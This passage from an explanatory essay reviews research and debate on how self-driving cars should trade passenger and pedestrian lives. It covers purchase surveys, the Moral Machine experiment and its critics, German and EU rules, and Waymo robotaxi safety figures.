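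The amount of information a veil of ignorance hides may also matter. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) showed Italian participants versions that hid more or less information, and measured their moral judgements and willingness to buy. The veil influenced moral reasoning, but its effect seemed to depend on the order in which participants learned the facts. Voters in a public debate learn the facts in no fixed order, so the effect on them is hard to predict from any one version.

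Even a law with public support could discourage people from buying self-driving cars. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) asked people in Britain and Japan about buying cars with a fixed ethical setting and cars that let the owner choose whether to save the most lives, the occupants or pedestrians. They analysed 186 British and 346 Japanese responses from convenience samples. In both countries, people were less willing to buy a car with a mandated setting, even though the researchers had told them that self-driving cars would cut accidents by at least 90%.

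This supports the suspicion that purchase intention fell in Study 6 partly because people disliked losing the choice. Takaguchi and colleagues argued that offering some choice may be best, because getting people into self-driving cars probably affects road deaths more than the setting they pick. But this leaves the social dilemma in place, since each owner can choose to protect the occupants. How many would do so may vary by country. Most British respondents wanted a car that prioritised either saving the most lives or protecting their own family, while the Japanese respondents preferred to save pedestrians. Morita and Managi's Japanese respondents had no option to put pedestrians first regardless of numbers.

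Attitudes measured before a law exists may also change once it does. Bert Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, studied moral judgements of a self-driving car that sacrifices its passenger to save more people, and found evidence that having a law in place can influence them. If so, passing a law might persuade some of its opponents, although people who approve of the car's decision may still not want to buy the car.

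### Risk instead of certain death

All of these scenarios, like the original ones, made the deaths certain, so they left out the small shifts of risk that Rahwan expected in practice. A person who refuses to buy a car that would certainly kill them in such a scenario might accept one that slightly raises their own risk to spare others a larger risk.

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, varied the risk to each side in experiments where participants programmed their own car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose to save the pedestrians, but their choices depended on the level of risk to each side. In a further experiment, participants were more likely to save the pedestrians when other drivers did the same. In a social dilemma of Dawes's strict kind, purely self-interested drivers would have ignored what others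 did. If real buyers also respond to others' choices, early habits could matter a great deal, much as Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan hoped when they wrote about social norms in their 2015 preprint.

Krügel and Uhl, in *The Risk Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), moved further from the trolley problem by asking people in a representative German survey how a self-driving car should drive through ordinary traffic situations. Participants were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users, and Krügel and Uhl suggested that the social dilemma may be milder when the stakes are risks. Both studies measured how people want a car to behave, but the 2016 warning about delay depends on whether they would still buy the car if the law required it to behave that way.

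## Reception, the Moral Machine, and self-driving cars in use

In June 2016, *Science* published the paper together with a commentary by Joshua Greene. Greene argued, as Science News reported, that people have to make their values "clear and consistent" before putting them into machines. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan (2016), in *Driverless Cars: Can There Be a Moral Algorithm?*, pointed out that Greene wanted moral theories precise enough to determine which rights people have and which trade-offs are just. Callahan didn't think philosophers could supply such theories, and expected drivers, manufacturers, insurers and regulators to "muddle through" without a moral algorithm.

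The psychologist Kurt Gray saw less need for consistency. He told Science News that people may want to save others when they think about a crash impersonally and to save themselves when their own life is at stake, but that workable compromises are still possible. One would be to have every self-driving car protect its passengers. There would still be fewer accidents, because the cars "won't speed, won't drive drunk and won't text while driving".

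This compromise gives up the extra lives that utilitarian cars would save, but it avoids the law that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan feared would delay adoption. Its weakness is that it may protect people outside the car too little. Shariff and colleagues thought regulators were unlikely to accept the strictest version, in which a car would protect its passengers from even a small danger, however large the risk to others. Events have supported Gray and Callahan's view that society does not have to settle its values first. Companies now run driverless taxis, although there is still no agreed rule on when a car may sacrifice its passengers.

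The paper, which reported six online surveys, received a great deal of press coverage. Rahwan's project page, *Moral Machine*, lists more than 30 articles and broadcasts about it, including pieces in the New York Times, Le Monde and El País. A week after publication, a US federal agency announced the fatal Tesla Autopilot crash, which probably helped to keep the subject in the news. In November the three researchers wrote a newspaper article, *Whose Life Should Your Car Save?* (2016). They pointed out that by then the US road safety regulator had also noted that self-driving cars might have to choose between risks to their passengers and risks to a larger number of pedestrians.

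### The Mercedes-Benz dispute

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a manager of driver assistance and safety systems at Mercedes-Benz, seemed to say that the company's cars would save their occupants over bystanders. He told the magazine *Car and Driver* at the Paris Motor Show, "Save the one in the car." Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, linked the remark to the paper in *Science* and noted that such a policy would seemingly make the cars more attractive to buyers.

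Von Hugo's reason had more to do with uncertainty than with sales. He argued that a car should save its passengers, whose survival it can ensure, because sacrificing them might not save the others. The surveys removed this uncertainty by telling respondents exactly who would live and who would die, so someone could approve of the sacrifice in the surveys and still agree with von Hugo about real crashes.

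Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, soon said that Car and Driver had misquoted von Hugo, according to Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*. Daimler said that programmers and machines have no right to weigh the worth of one life against another, and that German law does not let them favour one person at another's expense. It said its engineers were focusing on avoiding such dilemmas, and that it would follow the law and whatever society found acceptable.

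This left open what a Mercedes would do if it could not avoid the dilemma. Jalopnik thought the company had no good answer, since promising to protect the occupants sounds monstrous, especially from a luxury brand, while promising to protect pedestrians means telling buyers that their own car might kill them. Bonnefon and colleagues had predicted something close to this when they listed public outrage and discouraged buyers among the dangers for manufacturers. But the dispute was about publicity, and it does not show how many people would have bought or refused the car.

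### The Moral Machine

On 23 June 2016, the day the paper came out, Bonnefon, Shariff, Rahwan and their colleagues launched the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza, who built it at MIT, describe its origin in *Inside the Moral Machine*. About six months before the launch, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan met in a bakery near MIT to discuss a follow-up to their study. That would have been around the end of 2015, just after the last of the six surveys. Awad and Dsouza modelled the site on personality quizzes so that people would share it. It crashed half an hour after going online.

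Awad said in an interview, *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, that the researchers wanted to vary many more features of a crash than an ordinary survey can, and to make the public realise that machines were beginning to make moral decisions. Some choices that made the site popular were bad for the science. For example, the team asked visitors few questions about themselves in order to keep them interested.

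Bonnefon and colleagues ended the 2016 paper with several open questions, including whether cars should take the ages of passengers and pedestrians into account. They also noted that moral attitudes to trading some lives for others differ between cultures. The Moral Machine addressed both points but not their questions about uncertain outcomes or blame, since every crash on the site offers two choices, each with a certain outcome.

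In each session, a visitor judges 13 crashes. The scenarios vary nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex and social status, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Because several factors change at once, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used a statistical method called conjoint analysis to estimate how much each one influences the choice. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, they analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

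The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was weak. None of the six personal characteristics the researchers examined, such as income and religiosity, reversed any of the preferences. Preferences varied more between countries. The researchers sorted 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, and the preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

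Visitors were not a representative sample of their countries, and many arrived through Reddit or videos of YouTubers playing the game. But their decisions are strong evidence that the wish to save more lives, which the 2016 surveys had found among Americans, is widespread. They have no bearing on the other half of the 2016 study, because visitors chose whom a car should spare, not which car they would buy. A social dilemma arises only if people are tempted to choose differently for themselves. The much smaller purchase surveys from Japan and China are more useful evidence about that in other countries than the site's 40 million decisions.

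### What happens when people can refuse to choose

Gray returned to the subject in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020). Bigman and Gray objected that the Moral Machine makes people choose between, say, killing a man and killing a woman, without letting them say that the car should ignore sex. They tested this with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. One group had to choose between two kinds of victim, and its answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. The other group could also say that the car should treat both kinds equally.

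Most people chose equal treatment when they had the option. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose to treat them equally did so. In a further study, 89.9% of participants preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, to one that also considered age, sex and status.

Awad, Bonnefon and their colleagues replied that the wording favoured equality. The first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, although the third option could just as accurately have read that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in another study, and support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points for half the questions. It remained very high for some questions, such as 92.6% for ignoring sex.

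The reply also included unpublished data from a page with one slider for each factor, which visitors could open after finishing their session. Visitors could put a slider in the middle to show that the factor shouldn't matter, and 585,531 of them moved at least one. The middle was the most common position for sex, fitness and social status, as Bigman and Gray would expect, but not for age, where most visitors still favoured the young. These data are weaker evidence than the number of visitors suggests, because each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced where the visitor left it.

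The disagreement matters a great deal for whether cars should favour children, but it does little to weaken the 2016 paper. In Bigman and Gray's main study, equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save many people or few. Most people said the car should treat passengers and pedestrians equally, and when the numbers differed, the most common answer was to save the larger group. A car that followed both answers would be utilitarian.

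### Are such crashes too rare to matter?

Other critics rejected the whole exercise. Awad and Dsouza recall a machine learning researcher who remarked that the trolley problem "wasn't critical even for trolleys". Engineers design self-driving cars to avoid collisions, and a car that drives at a sensible speed and monitors the road should almost never have to choose a victim. If a collision does seem imminent, braking hard in a straight line is usually the safest response, because a tyre braking at its limit has little grip left for steering. The car also can't predict exactly what would happen if it swerved. In 2026, the French motoring site Caradisiac reported that David Twohig, who had worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, called the dilemma a myth.

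This objection seems right as a prediction about crashes, and Awad concedes in the interview that cars will not face the specific dilemmas on the website. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, defended the subject on other grounds. A bull bar is a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects it in a collision but makes it more dangerous to anyone it hits. Somebody who fits one never picks a victim, but over many vehicles and trips, the bars move harm from the people inside to the people outside, and software can do the same.

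Suppose, using invented numbers, that self-driving cars pass a cyclist while a truck is in the next lane a billion times a year. If the cars keep close to the cyclist, each pass has a 3 in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist and a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the passenger, so about 30 cyclists and 10 passengers die each year. If the cars keep closer to the truck, the deaths might be 10 cyclists and 20 passengers. An engineer who sets the cars to keep closer to the truck saves ten lives a year overall by putting more of the risk on passengers, even though no single pass requires a choice between two people's lives.

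Human drivers make this trade-off too. In *Driverless cars come with ethical tradeoffs* (2017), Shariff described drivers who edge away from a truck and towards a cyclist, and said that drivers already apportion risk this way all the time. A programmer, however, does it in advance and for a whole fleet. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) proposes handling such decisions with the methods used for radiation exposure and industrial safety, and taking into account how vulnerable people are and whether they have agreed to the risk. A pedestrian has not agreed to it, unlike a passenger who chose to get into the car.

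The reply argues well that self-driving cars raise moral questions even if they never face a trolley problem, but it is less successful as a defence of the 2016 results. A buyer who is horrified by a car that would drive into a wall may not care, or even find out, about a car that keeps 20 centimetres closer to trucks. If the trade-offs are mostly of this kind, people have less reason to refuse the cars, and the warning that a law would scare off buyers is much weaker. People may also have less reason to demand a self-protective car.

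### What official rules require

Germany was the first country to issue official guidelines on these choices. An ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry published 20 rules in 2017. The first two make safety the main purpose of automated driving, and the seventh puts human life above animal life. The ninth prohibits any distinction between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues point out that this conflicts with Moral Machine users' strong preference for sparing children. They expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices children in a dilemma.

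The commission was cautious about sacrificing a passenger to save several pedestrians. It said that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but did not require it. It also said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. This seems to count against a car that protects its passengers regardless of the harm to bystanders.

In 2020, a European Commission expert group chaired by Bonnefon thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. The group considered the car's behaviour acceptable if it follows from how the car distributes risk in ordinary driving, as long as this makes the roads safer and treats different kinds of road users fairly. So it did not recommend the law that respondents to the 2015 surveys had disliked.

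Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving gives human life the highest priority and forbids cars to weigh people by their personal characteristics. The European Union's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban. They also forbid putting the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside it, which rules out a strictly self-protective car. But neither Germany nor the EU has yet adopted the kind of law that participants considered in Studies 5 and 6, which would require a car to kill one passenger to save ten pedestrians.

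### Robotaxis

The surveys were about cars that people buy, but many of the driverless cars now on the road are robotaxis, which a company owns and passengers hire by the ride. Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon who writes about the safety of autonomous systems, reports in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that Waymo's cars have driven more than 220 million miles. According to the company, they had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers on the same roads. Slotkin adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions.

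This is strong evidence for the premise that self-driving cars can prevent most serious crashes, at least where Waymo operates, but weaker evidence about deaths. US traffic kills roughly one person for every 80 million miles driven, so at that rate human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. Crashes that force a choice between a car's passengers and a larger group of pedestrians would be much rarer, and Waymo's record can't show how its cars would handle them.

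The record is more informative about how the benefits are spread. Waymo reports 93% fewer injuries to pedestrians and 84% fewer crashes involving cyclists. People outside the cars have therefore benefited greatly, as Gray predicted they would even if the cars always protected their passengers. Cyclists seem to have gained somewhat less than pedestrians. For every 100 pedestrian injuries and 100 cyclist crashes with human drivers, these figures would leave 7 and 16. In the interview, Awad raised a more extreme case, asking whether people would accept much safer cars if 80% of their remaining crashes involved cyclists. Cyclists may be harder to predict, so the gap in Waymo's figures doesn't mean that its software favours anyone.

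Hiring a ride also changes the social dilemma. The 2016 argument was about individual owners, each of whom gains a little safety by choosing a self-protective car. A robotaxi passenger has no such choice, because the company sets one policy for its whole fleet. Passengers could still prefer a company that promised to put them first, so the temptation to favor passengers shifts to the companies competing for them. Companies also have reasons to protect pedestrians, since they may have to pay for injuries and could lose permission to operate in a city after one scandal. Many passengers probably walk more than car owners do, so they have more to gain from pedestrian safety.

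A law would also work differently for robotaxis, because it would bind a few companies and the public would respond by taking or avoiding single rides, not by deciding whether to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a car. Someone nervous about the software can try it once. The purchase ratings from Study 6 are therefore a poor guide to how robotaxi passengers would respond to the same law.

Distrust has almost certainly slowed the adoption of self-driving cars. In 2017, Shariff and colleagues cited a survey in which 78% of Americans said they were afraid to ride in one and only 19% said they would trust it. Slotkin wrote in 2026 that strong safety data still hadn't increased public trust, because most people think they drive better than average and compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves. Slotkin's essay opens with a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when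 some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the road. Nobody was hurt, but the incident led to critical news coverage and a city official's call for a hearing. The criticism was about the obstruction, not about whom the cars would sacrifice in a crash.
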